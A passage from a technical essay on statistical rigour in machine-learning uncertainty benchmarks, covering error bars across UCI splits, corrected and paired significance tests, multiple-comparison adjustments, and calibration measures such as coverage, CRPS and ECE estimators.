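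Small gaps can depend on very few images. The difference of 0.006 nats per image between dropout and the ordinary WideResNet on CIFAR-10 adds up to 60 nats over the whole test set. Thirteen images would produce that difference if one model gave their true classes a probability of 0.1 and the other gave them 0.001.

Some of those images have wrong labels. Suppose 50 labels in the CIFAR-10 test set, or 0.5%, were wrong. A network that correctly recognised the objects and gave each wrong label a probability of 0.001 would lose 6.9 nats on each of these images, which adds 0.035 to its average NLL. A network that gave those labels 0.01 would add 0.023. The difference of 0.012 is twice dropout's lead. Hedging against labelling mistakes in this way is correct for predicting the recorded label, but a user who wants to know what is in the picture would prefer the first network. Mislabelled images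 also push the fitted temperature up, since they look like very confident errors.

Near-duplicates lower the test NLL. Some test images are almost identical to training images, and a network that has memorised the training set classifies them correctly with high confidence. If 500 of the CIFAR-100 test images had an NLL of zero for this reason, an NLL of 0.797 on the full test set would correspond to 0.839 on the remaining images. The benefit is probably uneven across methods, since a method that fits the training set closely gains more than one that adds noise to its weights.

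Years of reusing the same 10,000 test images add a further bias. Researchers have chosen architectures, learning-rate schedules and whole methods after seeing results on these images, and published methods tend to be those that did well on them. Test-time cross-validation avoids this bias only in the choice of temperature. For the Laplace approximation, Ashukha and colleagues chose the noise scale on held-out images and then reused it for networks trained on the full training set, so the test images did not affect that choice. Other researchers can do the same for every setting they tune.

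If papers published each model's loss on every test image, readers could drop mislabelled and duplicated images, refit the temperatures on the remaining images, and check whether the ranking holds.

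## Deciding whether a difference exceeds the noise

A gap in a results table is evidence for a method only if it is larger than chance would produce between two equally good methods. If researchers repeated an experiment from scratch, the score would change for four reasons:

- the new test cases would be easier or harder;
- the network would learn from different training cases;
- the training would start from different random weights and see the data in a different order;
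- the search for good settings would use different validation data and might choose differently.

Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, separate two questions that need different error bars. Someone choosing which of two trained networks to deploy only needs to worry about the test cases. A paper that claims one training method is better than another needs to allow for all four sources. Published error bars usually cover only some of them:

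| Error bar | Test cases | Training cases | Random starts | Tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread over random UCI splits | yes | yes | yes, if each split has a new start | only if the search is rerun on each split |
| Spread over seeds on the standard CIFAR split | no | no | yes | no |
| Spread of one network's loss over test cases | yes | no | no | no |

Dropout's test log-likelihood on Boston had a standard deviation of about 0.25 across the 20 splits. If its errors were Gaussian and its error bars had the right width, the standard deviation would be 0.71 for a single district and 0.10 for the average over a test set of 51. The excess probably comes mainly from a few districts with very large errors, which appear in only some of the test sets, and partly from differences in training.

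### A standard deviation printed as a standard error

The standard deviation across splits measures how much the score varies between splits, while the standard error measures how far the average over all splits is likely to be from its long-run value. For 20 independent results, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √20, or about 4.5.

The first version of *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* reported a standard error of 0.85 for dropout's RMSE on Boston. In October 2016 Gal and Ghahramani added a footnote saying that they had mistakenly scaled up dropout's standard errors by a factor of 4.5, and corrected this one to 0.19. Since 4.5 is about √20, the original numbers were almost certainly standard deviations. The corrected standard error for Protein may still be wrong. It was reduced from 0.04 to 0.01, but Protein has only five splits, so the original number should have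 been divided by √5, which gives about 0.02.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues copied the uncorrected error bars for dropout into their table of deep ensembles, along with the error bars for PBP, which were real standard errors. The Boston row therefore has 3.01 ± 0.18 for PBP next to 2.97 ± 0.85 for dropout, although the two methods vary about equally from split to split.

The ensemble's RMSE on Boston has an error bar of 1.00, and the paper does not explain what the bar measures. It must be a standard deviation, because a standard error of 1.00 would imply a standard deviation of 4.5 across splits. That is more than the ensemble's mean RMSE of 3.28 and five times dropout's standard deviation. The other rows are consistent with this, since the ensemble's RMSE bars are 0.58 on Concrete and 0.17 on Power, close to dropout's uncorrected bars of 0.53 and 0.18. The ensemble's NLL on Naval has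 a bar of 0.05 in the main table but 0.26 in the appendix.

The results depend on how the error bars are interpreted. In every row below, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues bolded both dropout and the ensemble to mark them as tied for best. The last two columns show the gap between the two methods divided by its error, calculated as the square root of the sum of the two squared error bars.

| Data set and measure | Better method | Gap | Gap ÷ error, if the bars are standard errors | Gap ÷ error, if they are standard deviations |
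| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy, RMSE | Dropout | 0.43 | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| Concrete, RMSE | Dropout | 0.80 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Yacht, RMSE | Dropout | 0.47 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Power, RMSE | Dropout | 0.09 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Boston, RMSE | Dropout | 0.31 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Boston, NLL | Ensemble | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Concrete, NLL | Dropout | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A difference is usually considered real if it is at least about twice its standard error. If the bars are misread as standard errors, every RMSE comparison is a tie. Read correctly, the bars show that dropout had a clearly lower RMSE on Energy, Concrete and Yacht. The ensemble's main result holds either way, since its NLL lead of 0.61 on Energy is 2.6 times the standard error on the incorrect reading and 11 times on the correct one.

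One sentence under the table explaining the error bars would have prevented the confusion, and some conferences now ask for this. *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?* (2026) reproduces a reporting checklist under which authors should state whether a bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, which sources of variation it captures, and how they calculated it.

### Why 20 splits are not 20 trials

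Dividing by √20 assumes that the splits are independent, but they all come from the same data. On Boston, 20 test sets of 51 districts give 1,020 scores for 506 districts, about two each. Because the splits are random, about 60 districts never appear in a test set and nearly 70 appear four or more times. Any two training sets share about 90% of their districts. If the 506 districts happen to suit one method, all 20 splits will tend to favour it.

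Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, worked out a correction. Suppose the scores from J splits each have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. Then

variance of the mean = σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/J]

average of the sample variance s² = σ² · (1 − ρ)

Positive correlation hurts twice. It makes the mean less certain, and it makes the scores look more alike than independent scores would. Dividing the first line by the second gives

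variance of the mean ≈ s² · [1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)]

The correlation ρ is hard to estimate, so Nadeau and Bengio approximate it. They assume that the loss on a test case depends on the case and the size of the training set, but not on which cases the training set contains. Under that assumption, ρ is the share of the data in the test set. For a 90/10 split, ρ is 0.1 and ρ/(1 − ρ) is 1/9, the ratio of test cases to training cases.

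With 20 splits, the variance of the mean is then (1/20 + 1/9)/(1/20) = 3.2 times the naive figure, and the standard error is 1.8 times as large. The 20 splits give about as much precision as six independent ones. Running more splits helps little, because the standard error is 0.40 of the standard deviation with 20 splits and would still be a third of it with infinitely many.

Dropout leads PBP by 0.11 nats on Boston. The two standard errors are 0.06 and 0.09, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.11 before correction and 0.19 after. The lead is therefore between half and one standard error, although Gal and Ghahramani wrote that dropout "significantly outperforms" the other methods on all data sets, except for RMSE on Yacht. Their claim holds up better on Concrete, where the lead of 0.12 nats is still about 2.4 times its corrected standard error. In the table above, the correction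 lowers the RMSE ratios to 3.1 on Energy, 2.5 on Concrete and 1.9 on Yacht.

In a conference version of the paper, Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction by simulation. They drew 500 data sets of 300 cases each from a collection of letter images and compared a classification tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier. Each test had a nominal 10% chance of reporting a difference that did not exist. The uncorrected test reported one much more often, while the corrected test did so about 10% of the time or slightly less often.

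*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, shows how much the correction can matter. Across 50 splits, one method led another by 0.025 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.040. The plain t-test gave t = 4.42 (p = 0.00006), while the corrected test, with the same 90/10 ratio as the UCI protocol, gave t = 1.73 (p = 0.09).

### How far to trust the correction

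The factor of 1.8 depends on an approximation, so the true factor could be smaller or larger. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) uses the corrected test and calls it conservative. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) studies a different kind of test built on data folds. It finds that the correction can overstate the variance in that setting, and that the plain paired t-test understates it whenever the folds are positively correlated.

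Eve and colleagues found that additional splits reduce variance more than the approximation implies. With 20% of the data in each test set, the approximation implies that averaging 20 splits cuts the variance by a factor of about 4 relative to a single split. On real data, mostly tissue scans and text, they measured reductions by a factor of up to about 11. However, they measured only the noise in one method's score that comes from the finite test set, not the variation from training, so their figure does not apply directly to a difference between two methods.

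The correction can also be too small. It ignores the effect of particular training cases, and UCI training sets overlap far more than test sets do. *Beyond Differences* (2026), a study of methods for estimating treatment effects, weights each source of variation by its own overlap:

ρ = (overlap of test sets) · s + (overlap of training sets) · (1 − s)

where s is the share of the variance between splits that comes from the choice of test cases. For a 90/10 split the overlaps are 0.1 and 0.9. If s is 1, the formula gives the same ρ as Nadeau and Bengio. If s is 0.75, ρ rises to 0.3, and the standard error from 20 splits is 3.1 times the naive one. This is a cautious estimate, because it counts all the other variation as shared between splits in proportion to the training overlap, and random starts are not shared at all.

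There seems to be no exact answer. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026) cites a 2004 proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that no estimate of the variance of k-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every problem. (K-fold cross-validation divides the data into k parts and tests on each part in turn.) The paper also cites a 2004 comparison in which Bouckaert and Frank recommended the corrected test because its results were the most replicable. The uncorrected p-values in the paper's own brain-imaging comparisons ranged from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵⁶ and should not be taken literally.

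No correction can make up for having only one data set. The result of a corrected test on the Boston housing data applies to similar housing data and may not hold for another city.

### Comparing two methods on the same cases

The calculations so far treated the two methods as if each had been run on its own random splits. That is the only option when one column of a table comes from another paper, but it discards information when the methods share splits. A test set with several unusual districts lowers every method's score. Ober (2022), in *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, observed that most of the variation across UCI splits came from the splitting, so one method could beat another on nearly every split even though their error bars overlapped.

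The remedy is to run both methods on the same splits, subtract their scores on each split, and calculate the standard error of the mean difference. Suppose two methods each have a standard deviation of 0.25 nats across splits on Boston, and their scores have a correlation of 0.9. The differences then have a standard deviation of 0.11 nats. With the correction for overlap, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.045 nats, compared with 0.14 in the unpaired calculation. A lead of 0.11 nats would be 2.4 standard errors in the paired comparison and 0.8 in the unpaired one.

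For 20 splits at 90/10, the paired test is short:

1. Calculate the 20 differences, their mean d and their standard deviation s.
2. Calculate the standard error, s · √(1/20 + 1/9) = 0.40 s.
3. Divide d by the standard error and compare the result with 2.09, the 5% threshold of a t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom.

The difference is significant when d is more than 0.84 s. If the differences are roughly Gaussian, a method at that threshold wins on about 16 of the 20 splits. Without the correction for overlap, winning on about 14 would be enough. Readers can use the number of wins as a rough check on any paper that publishes its scores for each split.

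*An Improved Variational Approximate Posterior for the Deep Wishart Process* (2023) tabulates the differences between methods on the UCI sets, with the standard errors of those differences. The table covers the ELBO, a training objective that bounds how well a model explains the training data, but the same layout would suit test log-likelihood. *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* uses the same splits for every method and runs paired t-tests over seeds. Its 60/20/20 division has a test-to-training ratio of 1/3, compared with 1/9 for a 90/10 split. With ten seeds, correcting for the overlap between training sets at that ratio would roughly double the standard error.

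### Pairing over test cases

Pairing also works within one test set, such as CIFAR's 10,000 images, where each image gives a difference between the two networks' losses. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of their mean is 0.3/√10,000 = 0.003, and dropout's 0.006-nat lead over the ordinary WideResNet would be two standard errors.

Without pairing, the same lead would be indistinguishable from noise. If each network's loss had a standard deviation of 0.6 across images, each score would have a standard error of 0.006, and the difference between them would have a standard error of 0.0085.

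The per-image differences in log-likelihood are mostly close to zero, with a few large ones, so the standard error depends heavily on how many images have large differences. Suppose one network scores 4.6 nats higher on 13 of 10,000 test images and the two networks tie on the rest. The mean difference is 0.006 nats, which is 3.6 standard errors from zero. If the first network instead scores 4.6 nats higher on 20 images and 4.6 nats lower on 7, the mean is the same but only 2.5 standard errors from zero. With so few images involved, a bootstrap is a useful check. It draws 10,000 images at random with replacement from the test set, recalculates the mean difference, and repeats this a few thousand times to see how much the mean varies.

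Deshpande and colleagues use a stricter rule. They calculate a 95% interval for each model's test log-likelihood, its score plus or minus two standard errors, and say that one model is better only if the intervals do not overlap. If the standard errors are equal, the scores must differ by at least four standard errors, though 2.8 would be enough for independent scores and less for paired ones. Their Laplace and Gaussian models differed by about 15 standard errors, so the stricter rule did not change the conclusion. On a UCI or CIFAR table, it would miss many real differences.

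The per-case calculation also gives a standard error for the UCI dataset Year, where papers print "NA" because there is only one split. The test set has about 51,500 songs. If the per-song differences between dropout and PBP had a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the mean difference would be 0.0013, and dropout's lead of 0.015 would be far larger than chance would explain for those two trained networks.

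Those two trained networks are not the two methods, however. A standard error over test cases does not include random starts. Suppose that retraining a CIFAR network with a new seed changes its NLL by a standard deviation of 0.003. For two methods A and B with R networks each and N test images, the approximate standard error is

√( s²/N + (s_A² + s_B²)/R )

where s is the standard deviation of the per-image differences and s_A and s_B are those between seeds. With one network per method it comes to 0.0052, and the lead of 0.006 is barely more than one standard error. With five networks each it falls to about 0.0035. Training more networks cannot bring it much below 0.003, because every one of them is scored on the same images.

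An error bar computed over seeds alone leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of test images. A method that gives nearly the same NLL on every run can have a tiny error bar in a CIFAR table, even though a different 10,000 test images would have moved its lead by 0.003 or more.

### Leave-one-out comparisons

Bayesian statisticians have the same problem with leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits a model once for each of n cases, leaving that case out, and scores the model on it. The difference between two models is the sum of n paired differences, and its usual standard error is √n times their standard deviation. This formula assumes the differences are independent, but they are not, because any two of the n training sets are almost identical. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020), by Tuomas Sivula, Måns Magnusson and Aki Vehtari,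 is about the error of these comparisons. A later version appeared in *Bayesian Analysis* in 2025.

Leave-one-out cross-validation on Boston would require training 506 networks, which is slow but possible. Ten-fold cross-validation also scores every district exactly once, with half as many training runs as the UCI protocol. The protocol's random splits can test one district four times and another not at all. The training sets in ten-fold cross-validation still overlap, so differences between folds need the same caution as differences between random splits.

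### Many methods and many data sets

A table that compares one new method with four rivals on ten data sets contains 40 comparisons. If all five methods were equally good, about two of these comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level on average. If the 40 tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference would be 87%.

Holm's procedure limits the chance of any false finding to 5%. It goes through the p-values from smallest to largest. With 40 tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/40, the next below 0.05/39, and so on. At the first failure, that test and all the remaining ones count as not significant. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* applies the procedure to 20 tests (five ways of combining estimates on four data sets) after correcting each test for overlapping splits, so its smallest p-value must be below 0.0025. *The Variance Brain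 Foundation Models Forgot* uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead, which limits the expected share of reported findings that are false and so allows more false findings. *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* states that it makes no adjustment, so a reader can apply one.

The other approach treats each data set as a single observation. If two methods were equally good, they would be equally likely to win on each of the ten UCI sets. One or the other would then win at least nine sets about 2% of the time, and at least eight about 11% of the time. Eight wins out of ten is therefore weak evidence, however many splits were run on each set. The Friedman test extends this idea to several methods by ranking them on each data set and testing whether their average ranks differ by more than chance. It uses only the order of the scores, so Naval cannot dominate the result, but it has little power with only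 a few data sets.

### A test with 250 scores per method

*Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET* (Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt, 2026) compares 11 methods on 22 public datasets of drug-like molecules, which is enough to show what a smaller comparison would have missed. The datasets contain between 475 and 13,094 compounds each after cleaning. Thirteen are for binary classification and nine are for regression. The methods are LightGBM (boosted decision trees), five versions of a single neural network, and a ten-network ensemble of each version.

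For every method and data set, they made ten different divisions of the compounds into five folds, keeping similar molecules together, and trained with five seeds on each fold, which gives 10 × 5 × 5 = 250 scores. Including tuning, they trained more than 1.8 million models from scratch.

Their main measures are the benchmark's own metric for each data set, the Brier score for yes-or-no questions, and the interval score, a proper score for prediction intervals, for numerical ones. Log-likelihood appears only in the appendix, so the exact percentages below may not hold for NLL, though the sources of noise are the same.

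An ensemble of networks with MC dropout had the best average rank on all three measures. Fredsgaard and colleagues then counted how often a small study would have found the same leader. They took one fold and one seed, shared by all data sets and methods, and went through all 250 possible choices:

| Measure | Data sets | Small studies that find the full study's leader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark's own metric | 22 | 37.2% |
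| Brier score | 13 | 20.4% |
| Interval score | 9 | 39.2% |

Picking one of the 11 methods at random would succeed 9% of the time. The figures are less alarming than they look because they partly reflect near ties at the top. On the Brier score, the leader had an average rank of 3.54, and an ensemble with a Bayesian last layer had 3.62. A small study that swapped those two would have done no harm, since the full study could not separate them either.

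Even with all 250 scores, many comparisons were inconclusive. On the Brier score, single-network MC dropout had an average rank of 7.69, more than four places behind the leader. The p-value for that gap is about 0.0014 on its own, but 0.069 after Holm's adjustment for all 55 pairs of methods. Only two of the ten other methods were significantly worse than the leader on this measure, because the test treats each data set as one observation and there were only 13. Adding folds and seeds would not have increased the number of observations.

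Average rank also hides differences between data sets. LightGBM's average rank on the benchmark metric was 6.36, but its rank on individual data sets varied from first to last, and it won more of them than any other method on both that metric and the Brier score. For each data set, Fredsgaard and colleagues averaged the scores within each of the ten divisions and used a procedure by Jason Hsu to find which methods could be ruled out as the best. Several methods usually remained, but on a number of data sets only LightGBM did.

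The study also found that, with five scores per method, one complete round of five folds reproduced the full ranking better than five seeds on a single fold. A paper that is limited to 20 runs on UCI data should therefore use 20 splits with one seed each rather than four splits with five seeds each.

Tuning was as unstable as the scores. Tuning on one validation fold selected the same configuration as tuning on all five in only 19% of cases for LightGBM and 18% for the basic neural network. Tuning on four folds raised this to 67% and 59%. The settings chosen on one fold also did worse across all five validation folds, although the study did not compare them on test data. If a paper tunes once on one validation set and then reports results over 20 splits, its error bars omit the variation from tuning.

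Fredsgaard and colleagues describe the limits of their own p-values. The ten divisions reuse the same compounds, so their spread measures sensitivity to how the data are divided, not uncertainty about new molecules. Some of the 22 data sets also share compounds, so they provide fewer than 22 independent observations. They also warn that failing to detect a difference does not show that two methods are equally good.

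## Measuring calibration directly

Even when a difference in test log-likelihood is too large to be noise, it can come from more accurate predictions rather than better calibration, so a paper that claims better calibration has to measure it directly. Each of the usual measures fails to detect some problems, and a useless model can score perfectly on several of them.

### Coverage and width

A 95% prediction interval for a Gaussian forecast runs from μ − 1.96σ to μ + 1.96σ. Coverage is the share of test answers that fall inside their intervals:

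coverage = (1/N) · Σ 1[Lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ Uᵢ]

Here Lᵢ and Uᵢ are the lower and upper ends of the interval for case i, and 1[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Coverage well below 95% means the model is overconfident, and coverage well above it means the intervals are too wide.

If a model's standard deviation is 20% too large for every case, its log-likelihood falls by only 0.03 nats. But its 95% intervals reach 2.35 true standard deviations on each side, so they cover 98.1% of the answers instead of 95%.

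Coverage estimates are noisy on small test sets. On a Boston split with 51 test cases, an average of 2.6 prices would fall outside a calibrated model's 95% intervals, compared with 1.0 for the model with the wide intervals. The calibrated model would have at most one price outside on 27% of such splits, so a single split may not distinguish the two. On Power, with 957 test cases, coverage has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so a gap of 3 points is clear.

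Benchmarks should report average interval width alongside coverage, because an infinitely wide interval covers everything. In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) describe a criterion that combines the two by multiplying average width by a penalty that grows exponentially as coverage drops below the target. They rate it among the most dependable metrics in their tests, but it gives a zero-width interval a perfect score of zero even though that interval covers nothing, so reporting coverage and width in separate columns is safer.

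### Checking every quantile

Coverage at 95% depends on only two points of the predictive distribution, while the probability integral transform (PIT) uses all of it. For each test case, the PIT is the probability the model gave to values at or below the true answer. If the model gave an 80% chance to a price of 30 or less, and the price was 30, the PIT is 0.8. For a calibrated model, the PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. A U shape means the distributions are too narrow, a hump means they are too wide, and a slope means the predictions are too high or too low on average. In a histogram with ten bins, error bars 20% too wide would put 6.2% of the cases in each of the two outermost bins and 11.9% in each of the middle two.

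A quantile calibration error condenses the histogram into one number. Dheur and Ben Taieb use

PCE = (1/M) · Σ | αⱼ − share of PIT values ≤ αⱼ |

with M = 100 evenly spaced levels αⱼ. It is zero for a calibrated model on unlimited data and 0.029 for the model with the wide error bars. On a finite test set even a calibrated model scores above zero by chance, by about 0.31/√N. That is 0.010 on Power but 0.044 on a Boston split, which is more than the whole effect of the wide error bars. A table of these errors on small data sets should therefore show what a calibrated model would get.

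### Right on average, wrong for each case

A model that always predicts the overall distribution of the target passes all of these checks, as the climatological forecaster does. On the Boston housing data, if prices were Gaussian, its 95% intervals would be $36,000 wide, compared with about $12,000 for a model with dropout's RMSE, and both would cover 95% of prices.

The same thing can happen less visibly inside a good model. If the errors again have a standard deviation of 0.3 for half the cases and 3.0 for the other half, an interval of ±4.9 around every prediction covers 95% of cases overall. But it covers only 90% of the noisy half and all of the quiet half, where ±0.6 would have been enough for 95% coverage.

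Sluijterman and colleagues showed by simulation that this can make the wrong method score better in a benchmark. Because they generated the data, they could compute the coverage at each input, averaged over 100 simulated data sets. They compared MC dropout with a bootstrap, which trains 50 networks on resampled copies of the data and adds the spread of their predictions to the estimated noise. Both methods assumed constant noise.

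In one simulation, the true noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 + x², with x between −0.5 and 0.5. The 90% intervals covered 86% of the test answers on average for the bootstrap and 83% for dropout, so the bootstrap did better on average coverage. At individual inputs, though, dropout's coverage was typically closer to 90%. Its mean squared gap from 90% was 0.005, compared with 0.011 for the bootstrap, which corresponds to typical gaps of about 7 and 10 percentage points.

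Another simulation had few training points in the middle of the input range. Coverage of the 80% intervals was 83.1% for dropout and 86.8% for the bootstrap, so dropout's was closer to the target. But where data were scarce, the bootstrap's intervals for the true function widened, as they should, while dropout's narrowed.

Their last simulation imitates Boston Housing. They fitted a random forest to the real prices and used its predictions as the "true" prices, then fitted a second forest to the first one's squared errors to set the noise. In most simulations, the 80% intervals covered slightly more than 80% of the test prices. For almost every district, though, the intervals were too wide or too narrow, and their coverage typically missed 80% by 18 percentage points for the bootstrap and 17 for dropout.

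Sluijterman and colleagues recommend building such simulations from the standard benchmark sets. A paper would then report the average interval width and the mean squared gap between each input's coverage and the intended level, at several confidence levels. The method depends on a stand-in for the truth, which for Boston was a random forest. A random forest is a step function, and a small smooth network fits it badly near the steps, so the coverage gaps on Boston may be larger than they would be on real housing data. The average coverage was bound to look good because they had tuned dropout's settings to give the right coverage on held-out training cases.

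Real data allow a partial version of the check. The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) sorts the test cases into B bins by predicted standard deviation and compares the stated and actual error in each:

ENCE = (1/B) · Σ | RMVⱼ − RMSEⱼ | / RMVⱼ

RMVⱼ is the root of the mean predicted variance in bin j. The binned comparison detects a model whose wide error bars do not go with large errors. It cannot detect a model that gives every case the same width, because binning by predicted variance cannot separate the cases. For such a model, coverage within groups defined by an input, such as cheap and expensive neighbourhoods, is more informative.

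Wibbeke and colleagues compared 13 metrics on 26 data sets and found that they often disagreed about the same model, so researchers could pick a flattering one. They recommend ENCE. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* instead favours a squared version of the quantile error, because it stabilised with the fewest test cases and a score of zero has a clear meaning. Part of the disagreement comes from how calibration is defined, since Wibbeke and colleagues count accurate predictions as part of it and the quantile error leaves accuracy out.

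### Proper scores that tolerate outliers

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is in the units of the target. For a Gaussian, with z = (y − μ)/σ and with Φ and φ the standard normal cumulative distribution and density, it is

CRPS = σ · [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) equals the absolute error when a forecast has no spread. The interval score needs only the two ends of an interval. For a 95% interval, it is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the true value falls outside. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, show that a weighted average of interval scores at many levels approximates the CRPS.

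Both scores grow linearly with a large miss, while the Gaussian log score grows with its square. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) gives the sensitivity to outliers under a Gaussian as 2 for the log score and 1 for the CRPS, where a fully robust score would have 0. The miss of ten standard deviations that lowers the average test log-likelihood on a Boston split by about 1 nat raises the average CRPS of an otherwise calibrated model by about 31%, so the CRPS reduces the outlier's effect without removing it.

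Whether that is desirable depends on the use. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turned out to be 190, one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the other with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The log score is better for the first forecast (−9.37 against −9.69) because its wider distribution put more probability on 190. The weighted interval score, where lower is better, is better for the second (87.8 against 103.9) because it was closer to 190. If the count were hospital beds, the second forecast would have prompted more preparation. They add that the log score may suit settings where a single badly misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

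Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, objects that the CRPS favours outcomes near the forecast's median, even if the forecast gave them little probability. Suppose the forecast is an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred on 0 and 4, each with standard deviation 1. The CRPS is 0.73 for an outcome of 2, midway between the peaks, and a worse 1.12 for an outcome of 0, where the forecast density is almost four times as high. Du concludes that an evaluation should always include the log score.

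The CRPS also changes little when the predicted width is wrong. The next table gives the long-run value of each measure when the true errors are Gaussian with standard deviation 1.

| Measure | Right width | 20% too wide | 20% too narrow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss in log-likelihood | 0 | 0.03 nats | 0.06 nats |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 95% | 98.1% | 88.3% |
| Coverage of 50% intervals | 50% | 58.2% | 41.1% |
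| Quantile calibration error (PCE) | 0 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| ENCE | 0 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| CRPS | 0.564 | 0.569 | 0.570 |
| Interval score, 95% | 4.68 | 4.96 | 5.14 |

The CRPS rises by about 1% in either direction. A 1% increase in all the errors would raise it by the same amount. The 95% interval score rises by 6% in one direction and 10% in the other. A paper can therefore use the CRPS to make a comparison less sensitive to outliers, but not to show that its error bars are the right size.

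### Expected calibration error

For classifiers, the standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the test cases into M bins by confidence, which is the probability of the predicted class, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) · | accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ) |

An ECE of 4% means that confidence and accuracy differ by 4 percentage points on average. This is easier to grasp than a log-likelihood in nats, but ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. Suppose half of a classifier's predictions have 60% confidence and are right 50% of the time, and the other half have 90% confidence and are right 99% of the time. With a separate bin for each half, the ECE is 9.5%. With one bin for all predictions, the mean confidence is 75% and the accuracy is 74.5%, so the ECE is 0.5%.

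Sampling noise biases the ECE estimate upward. ECE averages the absolute gaps between accuracy and confidence, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling. With 15 equally filled bins and confidence near 80% throughout, a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an estimated ECE of about 3.9% on 1,000 test cases and 1.2% on 10,000.

ECE also measures calibration only for the predicted class. Suppose a classifier assigns 70% to cat, 29% to dog and 1% to frog for every image in a group that is actually 70% cats, 1% dogs and 29% frogs. Its ECE on this group is zero, but its calibration error in the log-loss decomposition is 0.94 nats.

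Because of these faults, Ashukha and colleagues argue that researchers should not rank models by calibration error. The bias differs between models, so a lower ECE may reflect only a smaller bias. Raising the temperature without limit also drives every prediction towards uniform probabilities, which have an ECE of zero on a balanced test set. Those predictions really are calibrated, so even a perfect estimator would not solve this problem. They also tested a variant of ECE that puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin, includes all classes and drops small probabilities. For VGG16 on CIFAR-100, the ranking of ensemble methods changed with the number of bins and the cutoff. They accept the variant for describing a single model.

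### Estimators without bins

Researchers have recently tried to estimate calibration error without bins or upward bias. Smooth ECE, which Jarosław Błasiok and Preetum Nakkiran introduced in 2023, replaces the bins with kernel smoothing and chooses the amount of smoothing automatically.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, use held-out data instead. For a yes-or-no classifier, their method fits a recalibration function on four fifths of the test cases and applies it to the rest. If the function would raise a prediction f, the case contributes y − f, where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If it would lower f, the case contributes f − y. The contributions average to the true gap between f and the frequency of yes when the direction is right, and to minus that gap when it is wrong. The expected value of the estimate therefore never exceeds the true error, and the size of each adjustment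 doesn't affect it.

The study tested the calibration-error estimators on 176 binary and 168 multiclass classifiers for tabular data, redrawing the labels from a fitted model so that the true error was known. Most estimators that fit and score on the same cases overestimated the binary absolute error on 69% to 98% of the draws, compared with 13% to 34% for the held-out versions. With more than two classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of five estimators, though it typically recovered only about 72% of the true absolute error. In the binary case, ordinary ECE with equally filled bins was statistically tied with V-ECE, and estimators that reuse the test cases ranked models better. V-ECE can also separate overconfidence from underconfidence, which a single ECE cannot.

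*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) proposes rankECE, a simpler estimator for two classes. It sorts the test cases by predicted probability z, multiplies each case's error y − z by its neighbour's, and averages the products. If the model is calibrated, neighbouring errors are independent and the average is near zero. If all its predictions are 0.1 too high, the average is near 0.01, the square of the gap. On 10,000 cases with predictions near 80%, chance moves the result by about 0.0016, which is small enough to detect a 10-point error but not a 3-point error, which contributes only 0.0009.

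The expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and it comes close when the miscalibration varies smoothly with the prediction. No estimator can be accurate for every distribution, however large the test set, so some condition like this is necessary. A published calibration error is therefore always an estimate under assumptions, and papers should state which estimator they used.

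### Is a proper score enough?

Some researchers hold that a proper score makes separate calibration measures unnecessary. The score already includes the calibration error, no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and estimating the score needs no bins. Berta and colleagues cite three recent papers that emphasize the total loss over calibration alone. A forecaster that ignores the inputs can still have a low calibration error, and fitting a temperature after training removes much of the calibration error anyway.

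Others reply that log-likelihood can hide poor calibration even though calibration affects it. In Dheur and Ben Taieb's large regression study, networks with and without quantile recalibration had similar NLL, but the recalibrated ones had clearly lower PCE. The networks without recalibration had more training data, which probably offset their worse calibration in the NLL. Readers also cannot tell from a log-likelihood of −2.46 whether a model's 95% intervals are reliable, but they can if told that the intervals cover only 88% of the test points.

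The first position suits choosing between models, especially if the chosen model will get a fitted temperature or noise level before use. The second suits anyone who will act on the predicted intervals or probabilities without adjusting them, such as an engineer who sets a safety margin from a 95% interval or a doctor who refers every patient above a 10% risk. It also suits papers that make claims about calibration, since a log-likelihood gain can't establish such claims.

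| Question | Measure | Report beside it |
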